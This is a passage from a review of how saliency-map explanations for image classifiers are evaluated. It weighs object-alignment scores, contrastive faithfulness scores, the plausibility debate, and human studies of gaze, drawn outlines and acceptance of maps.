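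The paper proposes four scores for maps that answer these questions. For each score, the researchers black out the most salient 10% of the picture, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and record the class probabilities at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better for all four.

| Score | Example question | What it measures as pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | The lead of "sports car" over "convertible" after hiding what favours "convertible" |
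| CGC | Why a sports car and not another car? | The average of the fall for "sports car" and the mean rise for the other cars |
| PGS | Why a car? | The mean fall across all the car classes |
| CGS | Why a car and not a truck? | The average of the mean fall across cars and the mean rise across trucks |

These scores measure faithfulness without using an object mask. The researchers compared ten explanation methods on four networks and three sets of pictures. Iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which combines gradients from several layers of a network, ranked first on all four scores for every network and set of pictures. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, its CCS was 25.07, compared with 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients, an older method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

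Three of the paper's four authors helped develop IIA, so an independent replication would be welcome. IIA ranked only third on CDROP, an existing contrastive score. The paper attributes this to problems with the score, partly because the ranking is "inconsistent with its focused and contrastive visual behavior", but that reasoning judges a measure of faithfulness by how the maps look.

A map could also do fairly well on CCS without locating any difference between the two labels. The label CCS tests is the network's top answer, so it already scores higher than its rival, and hiding background that neither label depends on would keep it ahead.

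The paper concludes that group questions are easier to answer than class questions, because PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC. But the four formulas measure different things, so their values aren't comparable. The paper also doesn't explain the scale of PGS, which reaches 46. Every group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so by the printed formula their average cannot fall by more than 0.2.

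The taxonomy is more useful than the rankings. It doesn't depend on them, and it identifies the questions for which the whole object is a sensible target. The paper's title describes the framework as "human aligned", but the paper includes no experiment with people, so how often people ask each kind of question is still unknown.

### When context is a good reason

Some context is good evidence, but an object-only standard treats all of it as a mistake. Suppose a blurry photograph shows a long vehicle that is equally likely to be a train or a bus. If rails appear in 90% of train photographs and 3% of bus photographs, seeing rails raises the probability of a train from 50% to about 97%. People would reason the same way, and most would accept "it's on rails" as an explanation. The water around a distant boat can help similarly. As with the husky's eyes, how much rails help depends on the alternative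 class, since they don't help to tell a train from a tram.

Rails can be grounds for believing that an image shows a train, even though they don't make something a train. A derailed train is still a train, so rails don't determine whether the label is correct. But a classifier has only the picture to go on, so its reasons can only be grounds for believing the label. Because a track can be empty, context shouldn't outweigh clear evidence from the object. A classifier that labels an empty track "train" relies on rails too much.

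Context can be sound evidence or a shortcut, depending on why it appears with the class. Trains need rails, so the two should appear together in almost any new set of photographs. But Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf pictures had snow in them because the researchers chose them that way.

*Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics* describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately when compared with dermatologists' diagnoses, but had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. Clinicians had included rulers when they already thought a lesion was more likely to be malignant. The ruler was evidence of the clinician's suspicion, so it would be of no use to a patient photographing a mole at home. According to the paper, such a model would miss many malignant lesions in new images.

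Rulers and rails both lie outside the object mask, so an alignment score penalizes them equally. Telling them apart requires knowing how the pictures were collected and where the classifier will be used, and neither the map nor the mask contains that information.

Researchers' intuitions about context are not very consistent either. *MARGIN*, which proposes another saliency method, favours its own maps for two pictures. One map marks ice cream and a spoon, and the other marks a fountain and the sky. *MARGIN* criticizes Grad-CAM for highlighting the trees behind the fountain slightly more than the fountain, calling this "not readily interpretable". The spoon seems a fair clue to "ice cream", but it is hard to see why sky is a better reason for "fountain" than trees are.

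A graded standard might work better than a strict outline. Lago and colleagues propose several levels of ground truth for medical images, from precise outlines of the lesion to indirect contextual cues. The definition of ObAlEx already allows this, since mask values may lie between 0 and 1. Rails, for example, could get 0.5. Someone would still have to choose the values for each class, and those values would reflect their opinion of which reasons are sound.

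The object-only standard doesn't work for labels that don't name an object. ImageNet includes classes such as "seashore" and "valley". If the mask for a seashore is the whole picture, every map gets a perfect EPG score, and if it covers only the sand, a map that also highlights the waves scores lower. An action such as riding a bicycle depends on how the person and the bicycle are positioned, so outlining only one of them leaves out part of the evidence. For a material such as wood, a small patch of grain may be enough, and the outline of the table doesn't explain why the label is "wood" and not "plastic".

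### Whether plausibility should be a criterion

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that plausibility is not a worthwhile goal in itself, and that researchers should not use it to evaluate or optimize methods of explainable AI (XAI). Many of the problems above would matter less if it were. They count IoU and the pointing game as measures of plausibility, so their argument applies directly to object alignment. They also cite a review in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations.

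They argue that an explanation method should be judged against the model's decision process, just as a telescope is judged against the object it is pointed at. A human explanation is the wrong standard because people and models decide differently. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise objects that alignment metrics test maps against prior knowledge that is independent of the model.

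Their main worry is the *misleading explanation*, a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction. If researchers keep the classifier fixed and choose a method with more plausible maps, the maps for the classifier's errors tend to become more plausible too. Jin and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 16 explanation methods on brain scans. The pattern follows almost directly from the definition, but it is still a problem for anyone who picks methods by their alignment scores.

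They also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, it can't help a person and a model together outperform both of them alone. In their setup, the person either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and decides alone, and is more likely to accept when the explanation is plausible. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. If the doctor accepts 70% of the model's answers regardless of whether they are right, the team's accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%. Any acceptance rate gives a weighted average of 80% and 90%, so the team can't beat the model.

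Suppose the maps look worse when the model is wrong, so that the doctor accepts 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 81% of all cases. The doctor decides 16% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right, which adds 12.8 points. The team's accuracy is then 93.8%, higher than either achieves alone. Plausibility can therefore be useful if it tracks correctness, and Jin and colleagues accept using it to improve team accuracy. But in their earlier tests on two medical tasks, they found no statistical difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

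Jin and colleagues' evidence that plausible maps persuade people is weaker. In their study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours, saw a model's answer with a heatmap, and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The mean rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't. The researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for whether the doctor had agreed with the model from the start, and doctors who already agreed may simply have liked the map more.

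Researchers can be misled in a similar way. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *AttributionLab* that when several methods give different maps for the same prediction, it is unclear which to trust. A researcher who chooses the map that highlights the object will find that the classifier appears to use the object, whether or not it does. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes the common practice of presenting individual, possibly cherry-picked examples that look reasonable. This practice invites the same bias.

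Defenders of plausibility start from the fact that people can't use an explanation they can't understand. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes further and calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of explainable AI. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) says users may benefit more from an explanation that fits their context and knowledge than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm, but grants that such an explanation can be unfaithful or untrue.

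Jin and colleagues give a good counterexample to the claim of necessity. A classifier has to tell bees from flies, and its heatmap for "bee" highlights the flower. The heatmap alone puzzles people, but with a caption describing the highlighted features, they can follow how the classifier reached its answer, even though a flower is a bad reason to call an insect a bee.

The students who saw the snow behind a husky highlighted understood that explanation well enough to stop trusting the classifier. The explanation made sense as an account of what the classifier did, but it didn't match the reason a person would give. Defenders of object alignment are right that explanations need to make sense as accounts of what the classifier did. But object alignment at best measures whether an explanation matches a person's own reason, so their argument does little to support it.

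*Sensible AI* (2022), which applies a theory of how people make sense of events, argues that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to search for the accurate one. It gives the example of a radiologist who might not try to interpret a saliency map accurately even though the model relies on spurious correlations.

An explanation method may still be both faithful and plausible, as *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) suggests from experiments on language tasks. It judged plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, a language model, so its result depends on how well those stand in for human ones. For image classifiers, it is safer to establish faithfulness first. An implausible map from a faithful method can then alert a user to a bad classifier, and selecting maps for their alignment would remove that warning.

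## What people look at and mark when they classify and explain

The claim that people's own reasons lie on the object means that the evidence they use should fall inside the object mask and cover much of the mask. Researchers have tracked people's eyes, asked them to draw around what matters, and hidden most of a picture to see which pieces are enough to recognize it. None of these methods records a reason directly, so what the results show depends on the details of each experiment.

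### Naming a picture and explaining the name

Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, compared where people look when they classify a picture and when they explain its label. They showed 160 photographs from 20 categories, such as lion, lemon, sofa and umbrella, to 62 people aged 18 to 37 recruited from a university.

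In the classification task, participants said the category aloud as soon as they recognized it. In the explanation task, they saw the same pictures with the correct labels and typed why each label fitted, based on how they had first classified the picture. The researchers asked them to imagine explaining this to someone who did not know the categories, such as a very young child.

For each person and picture, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which summarizes the eye movements as a few regions and the chances of moving between them. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups by how similar their patterns were. In both tasks, an "explorative" group looked over a wide area and a "focused" group concentrated on part of the foreground object. Because the researchers set the number of groups in advance, these may be the ends of a continuous range rather than two distinct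 ways of looking.

Focused participants named the pictures a little faster than the others, in 945 milliseconds on average compared with 1,015, and were about as accurate. People explored the pictures more when explaining than when classifying. This difference was large, about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the change between tasks. How someone looked at pictures in one task did not help predict how they looked at them in the other.

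Qi and colleagues suggest that people naming a picture need only enough information to decide, whereas people explaining a label look for everything relevant. If so, some of what they look at while explaining played no part in recognizing the picture. The instructions may have added to this, because the sample explanation, for an elephant, listed the trunk, tusk and ear, and the researchers reminded participants of it when their explanations contained too little. Participants were probably searching the picture for things to write as well as recalling how they had recognized it.

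### What people wrote

Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, had already reported the explanation task on its own. They put 47 participants in the explorative group and 15 in the focused group. The explorative group used more visual language, such as "black and white stripes", and the focused group used more words close in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for "sofa".

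Two computer vision experts rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation would teach the category to someone new to it. The explorative group's explanations averaged 4.4 and the focused group's 3.7. But when another 124 people tried to guess the label from the text alone, they guessed 63% of the focused group's labels correctly and 53% of the explorative group's. All four figures allow for differences in English proficiency, since only seven of the 62 participants were native speakers.

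The experts' ratings are fairly weak evidence about teaching. No beginner tried to learn a category from the explanations, and the researchers told the experts to judge how well each explanation taught through visual features, which favours visual language. The guessing test measures something people did, but it only shows what helps readers who already know the category, such as sofas.

These written explanations cast doubt on the idea that a person's reason for choosing a label can be outlined on the image. A saliency map can show where a sofa is but not that a sofa is a kind of seat. How much this matters seems to depend on the category. For natural categories such as lemons and zebras, participants looked around more widely and used more visual words. For artificial categories such as brooms and laptops, they used more words related to the label.

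A written explanation may also be a reconstruction. People recognize a lemon in about a second, without noticing how they do it, and can then list its colour and shape because they know what lemons look like. The list may describe the lemon accurately but not include the features they used to recognize it.

### Gaze, outlines and saliency maps

Qi and colleagues (2024) also measured how closely object masks drawn by people matched the explorative group's gaze during the explanation task, which comes close to testing object alignment directly. They did the same for three kinds of saliency map from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier: Grad-CAM, RISE, and a version of RISE that corrects for its random masks covering some pixels more often than others.

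The masks are outlines drawn without running any classifier. They matched where these people looked better than Grad-CAM, one of the most popular explanation methods, and about as well as RISE. Only the corrected version of RISE did better.

Qi and colleagues conclude from corrected RISE's higher score that people attend to important features and don't simply follow the object's outline. They are probably right, but the comparison puts masks at a disadvantage. The researchers blurred the gaze data into smooth maps, while a mask has a hard edge and the same value at every pixel on the object. A blurred mask might have scored as well. The comparison also measures overall similarity, not the share of people's gaze that fell on the object.

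All three kinds of saliency map resembled people's gaze during explanation more than their gaze during classification, and resembled the explorative group's gaze most. Qi and colleagues infer that saliency maps highlight everything relevant to the classifier's decision, much as people do when they explain. A simpler possibility is that the similarity comes from breadth, because explorative participants looked at more of each picture and saliency maps often spread over much of it.

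They also suggest that RISE matched people better than Grad-CAM because it changes the picture and measures the effect, and people like explanations that refer to observable causes. This is hard to establish with so few methods, because RISE and Grad-CAM also differ in other ways, including how coarse their maps are.

The parts of a picture that people look at are not necessarily the parts a classifier uses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, reused the gaze data for 144 of the pictures and treated each gaze map as an explanation of a classifier. They deleted each picture 1% at a time, starting with the places people had looked at most, and recorded how the classifier's confidence changed. They also ran the test in reverse, adding the same places to a black image.

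For both classifiers tested, ResNet-50 and Xception, the gaze maps were less faithful than maps from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Gaze from the explanation task was more faithful than gaze from the classification task, which fits the idea that people look at more of the evidence a classifier might use when they explain a label. The difference may also reflect how much data each map contains. People who name a picture in a second make few eye movements, so their maps provide little basis for ranking the places nobody looked at.

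Liu and colleagues then built an explanation method with eight adjustable numbers and tuned it to imitate people's gaze. Its maps correlated with gaze from the explanation task at above 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. In most cases they were slightly less faithful to the classifier than the Grad-CAM maps, apparently because they were tuned to match gaze.

The result was different for object detectors. Liu and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched driving scenes for vehicles. In most tests, their gaze maps were more faithful to the detectors than maps from existing explanation methods, and tuning a method to imitate gaze improved its faithfulness. One reason may be that the task is to find a location, so both a person and a detector have to attend to the vehicle. Existing methods also gave poor maps for detectors, so they were easier to outperform. From image to image, maps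 that looked more like human gaze were only slightly more faithful when tested by adding pixels (correlations of 0.09 and 0.18 for the two detectors), and no more faithful when tested by deleting them.

Liu and colleagues measure a map's plausibility by its similarity to human gaze. This assumes that people find a map convincing if it marks what they would have looked at. Whether they do is a separate question from where they look.

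*Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model* (Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues, 2021) treats matching people's gaze and covering the whole object as compatible goals. It presents SIDU, an explanation method designed to highlight entire objects, criticizes other methods for marking only part of a clock, and compares SIDU's maps with people's eye movements. But people may well look mainly at a clock's hands, in which case a map of the whole clock would match their gaze less closely than a map of only the hands, even though it covers the object better.

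### When the label names a scene

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, tested whether people's attention depends on the kind of picture and on how researchers measure it. Their 25 participants sorted 60 pictures into six categories by pressing keys. Lighthouses and windmills were defined by one object, offices and dining rooms were defined by an arrangement of objects, and deserts and wheat fields had no defining object.

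Participants went through the pictures three times. The first time, they only classified the pictures while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, the researchers asked them to look deliberately at the areas most relevant to their decision. The third time, they classified each picture and then drew a line around the relevant area with a mouse.

The researchers combined the participants' data for each picture and kept the 5% of the picture that received the most attention. They did the same with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. They then measured the fraction of one 5% area that lay inside another, which would average about 0.05 if the areas were placed at random. The table gives the results for ordinary gaze and for drawing, along with the share of the picture that at least one participant looked at or drew around.

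| Type of picture | Overlap of gaze and Grad-CAM | Overlap of drawing and Grad-CAM | Overlap of gaze and drawing | Picture looked at | Picture drawn around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Offices and dining rooms | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 18.5% | 73.7% |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 22.6% | 60.5% |

The claim that people's reasons lie on the object holds fairly well for lighthouses and windmills. Participants drew around the object with little else included, and some traced the individual blades of a windmill. But they marked and looked at the upper part more, which Müller and colleagues describe as more diagnostic, while Grad-CAM tended to highlight the lower part. All of these areas could lie inside the object mask, so an alignment score might not reveal the disagreement.

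The preference for the top may also depend on the choices available. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall buildings, and the lamp or blades at the top tell them apart. If the alternative had been a dining room, almost any part of the tower would have been enough. Müller and colleagues make the same point about offices, where seeing a person in the picture already rules out a desert, so a glance may be enough.

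Participants did not agree on what to mark in offices. Some drew around a computer screen, some around the desk and some around nearly the whole room. They agreed more on dining rooms, where they usually marked the table and the objects on it. The table lists 73.7% for both kinds of room together, but this counts every area that at least one of the 25 people marked, so a typical drawing wasn't necessarily that large. In deserts, some people outlined all the sand and others a small patch of it. These drawings had an overlap of 0.06 with Grad-CAM, which is about what chance would produce.

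How much results differ between kinds of picture depends on how researchers compare the maps. When Müller and colleagues compared whole maps instead of the top 5%, Grad-CAM correlated with drawings at 0.54 and with gaze at 0.28, and the kind of picture made no significant difference. The agreement on lighthouses therefore applies to the places that received the most attention, not to how attention was spread over the picture.

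The experiment also shows why where people look can't be taken as their reason for choosing a label. In the lighthouse pictures, people often looked at boats. Müller and colleagues treat the boats as a distraction, but a boat is also a fair clue that a tower is a lighthouse and not a windmill, and eye tracking can't show whether the boats distracted people or helped them choose the label. People also always looked at a person in an office. Faces attract the eye in any task, so they might have looked for that reason alone, but they also included the people in their drawings. Only three of the indoor pictures, all of offices, had anyone in them, so a person was a clue to the label in this set.

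Gaze maps can also miss evidence that people use. According to Müller and colleagues, people grasp the gist of a scene before they move their eyes, then use it to decide where to look. Someone might notice the coastline in their peripheral vision and look directly at the lighthouse, and the gaze map would show only the lighthouse.

Drawing avoids some of these problems because people choose the area deliberately, but they have to guess what the researchers want. A person asked to mark the relevant area in a picture of a windmill may outline the windmill just because the label names it. Some of the agreement between drawings and objects could come from people interpreting the task this way.

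### The parts that are enough

Hiding parts of a picture gets closer to the evidence people use, because it tests whether they can still recognize the object from the parts left visible. As *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* points out, the visual system may detect a feature without using it to recognize the object. In 2001, Gosselin and Schyns introduced Bubbles, a technique for finding which features matter for recognition. It shows the picture through a few round openings in a mask, moves them at random from trial to trial, and records whether the observer answers correctly. Comparing many trials shows which regions tend to be visible when the answers are correct.

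Bubbles requires observers only to choose an answer, not to explain their choice, so it works even with rats. In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, rats learned to lick one of two sensors to indicate which object they saw, usually after 3 to 12 weeks of training. The researchers then used Bubbles to find which features the rats' choices depended on.

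*Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* used the technique to study how people tell cars apart. People tended to answer correctly when they could see some regions of a car, called diagnostic, and wrongly when they could see others, called "anti-diagnostic". An object mask can't represent this difference because it gives full credit to both kinds of region. The regions also varied from person to person, so two people looking at the same car may have different reasons for their answers.

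The useful region of the same picture can change with the label. *Dynamic Construction of Reduced Representations in the Brain for Perceptual Decision Behavior* used a Salvador Dalí painting in which the same patch of canvas can be seen as either a pair of nuns or a bust of Voltaire. The researchers revealed random samples of the painting and worked out which features led each observer to report the nuns and which led them to report Voltaire. An outline around the patch would have aligned equally well with both answers.

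One weakness of Bubbles is that a person who sees only fragments of a car may rely on details they would ignore if the whole car were visible. The results show which parts are enough to recognize the car under those conditions. They probably also show something about normal viewing, but not exactly what people use when nothing is hidden.

Bubbles needs many trials per picture, so it is hard to apply to a large collection. Clicktionary, an online game described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), lets people choose the openings themselves. One player, the teacher, sees a picture and uncovers the regions that seem most informative. The other, the student, starts with a blank image and tries to name the object. Averaging over many pairs gives a map of how often teachers uncovered each pixel.

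Its successor, ClickMe, replaces the student with a neural network, so one person can play alone. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) reports that ClickMe produced 500,000 maps. Linsley and colleagues report in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) that the maps often emphasize some parts of an object over others. They kept every map, including those from rounds in which the network failed to recognize the object, so a region marked on a map wasn't necessarily enough for the network to recognize the object.

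The researchers therefore tested the maps on people, who had to decide quickly whether a picture contained an animal when only some of its features were visible. Participants did better when ClickMe maps determined which features were shown than when Salicon maps did. Salicon maps reflect what catches people's attention when they aren't looking for anything in particular, so this is good evidence that the parts ClickMe players chose were useful to other people, not just eye-catching.

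It is less clear how much of the object these parts cover. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) finds that ClickMe maps for ImageNet pictures mostly stay on the object rather than its context but, unlike object masks, highlight its "front" or "face". The maps therefore fit the claim that people mark the object, but not the claim that they mark all of it.

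Any percentage would depend on how many players must uncover a region for researchers to count it. The region that at least one player uncovered will be much larger than the region that most players uncovered, just as the drawings of 25 people together filled most of an office. Suppose a dog fills 30% of a picture and players concentrate on its face, which fills 6%. A map of the face would have a perfect EPG score but would cover only a fifth of the dog, so its IoU with the dog would be 0.2. A map of the whole dog would have an IoU of 1 with the dog but only 0.2 with the region people chose. IoU with the object mask would therefore rank the map of the whole dog above the map of the face, even though the map of the face better matches what people chose.

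The rules of Clicktionary also shape its maps. Each opening is 18 pixels square, or about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 picture. After the first click, new openings appear wherever the teacher moves the mouse, so teachers may uncover places near the starting point because they were on the way. Teachers also have good reason to begin with the part that best identifies the object. The game is therefore useful for finding distinctive parts, but its maps may understate the role of the rest of the object and the surroundings, which would be slow to uncover.

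Linsley and colleagues argue that ClickMe players probably chose what they themselves found informative, rather than learning what the network responds to and choosing that. The 2022 paper found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet agreed less with the ClickMe maps of players' choices. This persisted when the researchers compared much coarser versions of the maps, so the disagreement wasn't only about fine detail.

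### What people can do without the object

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), Zhu, Xie and Yuille compared how much people and image classifiers rely on context. They used bounding boxes to separate objects from backgrounds, trained some networks only on the objects and others only on the backgrounds, and showed people both kinds of picture. People did better than the networks on the objects but worse on the backgrounds. They conclude that people pay more attention to the object and that networks put more weight on context.

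This supports the claim that people's reasons lie mainly on the object, but the comparison has limits. The networks had trained on pictures with the object removed, and people don't get that practice in everyday life. A bounding box also includes some background around the object, so people who saw "only the object" may have had a little context. When the box is cut out, the hole can reveal the object's size and proportions, and a network that has seen many such holes could learn to use them.

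Accuracy on backgrounds alone also doesn't show how much a network or a person uses the background when the object is visible. Networks that can name an object from its surroundings might ignore them when the object is there, and people who do badly on empty backgrounds might still benefit from context when the object is small or blurred. To find out how much people use context, researchers would need to compare their speed and accuracy on whole pictures with their speed and accuracy on the objects alone. If people were slower or less accurate without the background, it had been helping them.

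Müller and colleagues' review of research on scenes suggests that people usually benefit when an object appears in its typical surroundings. They use those surroundings to predict where to look, such as the sky for an aeroplane. But they can still recognize an object in an unusual place, where a classifier may fail. In the researchers' own experiment, Grad-CAM missed a lighthouse in the snow, and for a lighthouse in a city it highlighted a car.

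## How people judge maps that cover the object well or badly

Someone who marked only the blades of a windmill as relevant might still accept a map that covers the whole building, or one that includes some of the sky. To find out whether people judge maps that cover the object to be better reasons than other maps, researchers have to show them maps and ask. Some have done this, but the study that measured alignment most carefully asked people about alignment instead.

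### Nine versions of one map

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people decide whether a saliency map fits an object. They made Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 using photographs from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet pictures with object masks. Each of the 90 participants (41 college students and 49 people from a recruitment website) completed 60 trials, each with a different map.

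In every trial, the participant saw a photograph with the object outlined, next to a grid of nine versions of the same map. Thirty participants saw binary masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold. Another 30 saw contour lines, like those on a hiking map, and the remaining 30 saw heatmaps. The nine versions differed in their display settings, so one mask might show most of the picture and another only a small spot. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object, and could select none. The measure of acceptance was the number of versions selected, from 0 to 9.

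The researchers chose maps that fit the object badly because they expected people to agree about the clear cases. To sort the maps, they thresholded each map halfway between its lowest and highest saliency and calculated the two coverage scores from Shared Interest. Each participant saw 20 maps of each kind.

| Kind of map | Share of object covered | Share of salient region on object | Highest possible IoU |
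|---|---|---|---|
| Spills over the object | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covers only a small part | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Misses some and spills some | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.48 |

The last column follows from the other two. If *c* is the share of the object covered and *p* is the share of the salient region on the object, then

IoU = 1 ÷ (1/*c* + 1/*p* − 1)

When *c* and *p* are both 0.65, the IoU is 0.48. Even the better maps in the study therefore fit the object poorly, and the results may not extend to maps that match it closely.

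### More overlap, more acceptance

Participants accepted more versions of a map when its IoU with the object was higher. The fitted slopes were 8.53 for contours, 7.96 for heatmaps and 4.36 for masks. A slope is the number of extra versions a person would accept if the IoU rose from 0 to 1, a rise none of these maps came near. For a more realistic rise of 0.3, the slopes predict about 2.6 more accepted versions for contours, 2.4 for heatmaps and 1.3 for masks.

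Zhao and colleagues think that people use the extra detail in contours and heatmaps to disregard faint saliency. A mask shows every pixel above the threshold in the same way, so a viewer can't tell which parts matter least. For a picture of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmap versions of a map, while another accepted only three mask versions of the same map. In the masks, the bear's upper and lower body appeared as separate regions. The heatmap viewer seemed to overlook the dark band between them, as well as some faint saliency around the bear.

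The alignment score for the polar bear map was the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how a designer displays the map. Responses also varied widely among maps with similar IoU. The researchers conclude that automatic alignment scores are not enough to evaluate explanations, even when the only question is whether people will see the map as aligned.

Part of the variation came from how tidy the maps looked. Participants accepted fewer versions when saliency was scattered over many levels, especially if the map spilled over the object. One participant accepted only two heatmap versions of a scattered map that included a rose hip and much else, while a simpler map that spilled over a bird got six. A more scattered map changes more between settings, so fewer of its versions are likely to fit. But people may also prefer a clean blob, and this experiment can't distinguish between these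 explanations.

### Spilling over the object and missing part of it

Participants were more forgiving of maps that spilled beyond the object than of maps that covered only part of it. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions of a spilling map and 2.41 of a map that covered too little. They also accepted more versions of the spilling maps than of maps that missed some of the object and spilled somewhat. For spilling maps, they accepted an average of 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

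The EPG score ranks these errors in the opposite order because it penalizes spill but not missing parts. Suppose an object fills 10 of a picture's 100 cells. One map highlights all 10 object cells and 35 background cells equally, and another highlights only 2 object cells. Their IoUs are almost equal, at 0.22 and 0.20, but their EPG scores are 0.22 and 1. A researcher who chose between these maps by EPG score or ObAlEx would pick the kind that participants accepted less often.

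People's tolerance of spill is less certain. Zhao and colleagues classified the maps at a threshold of 0.5, but participants saw them at nine different thresholds. A mask that spills over the object at 0.5 may fit it well at 0.8. Participants tended to choose higher thresholds, which shrink the visible region, for maps that spilled, and lower thresholds for maps that covered too little. So some of the versions they accepted may have had little spill left. The average count depends on both how much spill people accept and how many thresholds remove it. Showing each map at one fixed threshold would avoid this problem.

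### Asked about overlap, not about reasons

Participants had instructions to consider whether the salient regions covered most of the object, stayed mostly on it, and covered its most characteristic parts. Acceptance rose with IoU, which is unsurprising given these instructions and the outline around the object. The result shows that people can see overlap and weigh some errors more heavily than others, but not that they would care about overlap if asked only whether the map gave a good reason for the label.

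The criterion about characteristic portions is more relevant to that question. A participant could have accepted a map of a dog's face because the face best identifies a dog. But people gave one answer for all three criteria, so we can't tell from the results how much this one affected their judgments. The researchers included it to help people judge maps that covered part of the object, and expected it to cause only small differences between participants.

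Some of the maps didn't explain the object's label. The researchers made a Grad-CAM map for each of the network's top five labels, and for the correct label too if the network's first answer was wrong. They removed near-duplicates, which left about three maps per picture. A participant could therefore approve a map for covering a dog even though the map explained the label "tennis ball". That is acceptable in a study of how people perceive overlap, but in a study of the network's reasons, participants would need to know which label each map explained.

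Zhao and colleagues treat the perception of alignment only as one step that comes before a person decides anything about the classifier. They also describe a hypothetical case in which the classifier's answer is "grass" but the map covers a beagle well enough for a person to expect "beagle", so good alignment would mislead the viewer.

### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked people about the explanations themselves. They expected localization to correlate strongly with how people evaluate maps, reasoning that people classify a picture by finding the object in it. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from either Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that passes only positive values back through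 the network and mostly highlights edges.

Participants worked through 12 ImageNet classes, with three maps for each. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the maps from 1 to 5. The averages below come from the paper's regression estimates.

| Method | EPG score | Satisfaction | Trust in the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.44 | 3.91 | 3.34 |
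| LIME | 0.41 | 3.87 | 3.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 3.98 | 3.35 |

None of the differences in satisfaction or trust was statistically significant. The confidence intervals rule out a satisfaction gap much larger than a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either of the other methods. So the method with the highest EPG score was not noticeably more satisfying or trusted.

This is weak evidence against the claim, because the EPG scores were so close. Even if ratings depend on alignment, a difference of 0.05 might have no visible effect. People also rated each method as a whole after seeing all its maps, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they preferred the well-aligned maps to the badly aligned ones. The methods' maps were also displayed differently. Grad-CAM's lay over the clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's over no photograph, although the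 original photograph always appeared separately above the map.

A high satisfaction rating also needn't mean that people thought the classifier had a sound reason for its label. One of the satisfaction items asked whether the maps were useful for evaluating the classifier. The students in the wolf-and-husky study could have agreed that a map highlighting snow was useful for this without thinking that snow was a good reason for the label.

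People's confidence in their reading of a map is also an unreliable guide to what the map shows. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

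### Marked areas in place of ratings

Collecting ratings for every new explanation method is expensive, so some researchers ask people to mark the important areas of each image once, then score maps against those marks. Mohseni and Ragan (2018) collected such marks in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*. They expected reviewers to generally choose the explanations closest to their own logic and background knowledge. But they worried that seeing an explanation might bias reviewers, so they had people mark the images without seeing any explanations.

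Ten people used a stylus to mark 100 ImageNet pictures from 20 categories. They outlined the area most important for recognizing the object, or the part without which they couldn't recognize it. The researchers combined the outlines into a weighted mask for each picture and compared the masks with LIME's explanations of Google's Inception v3 network. They found that 39% of what LIME highlighted was in the marked area, and that LIME covered 58% of that area. They attribute the low 39% to LIME highlighting irrelevant regions, such as two patches away from the cat in one picture.

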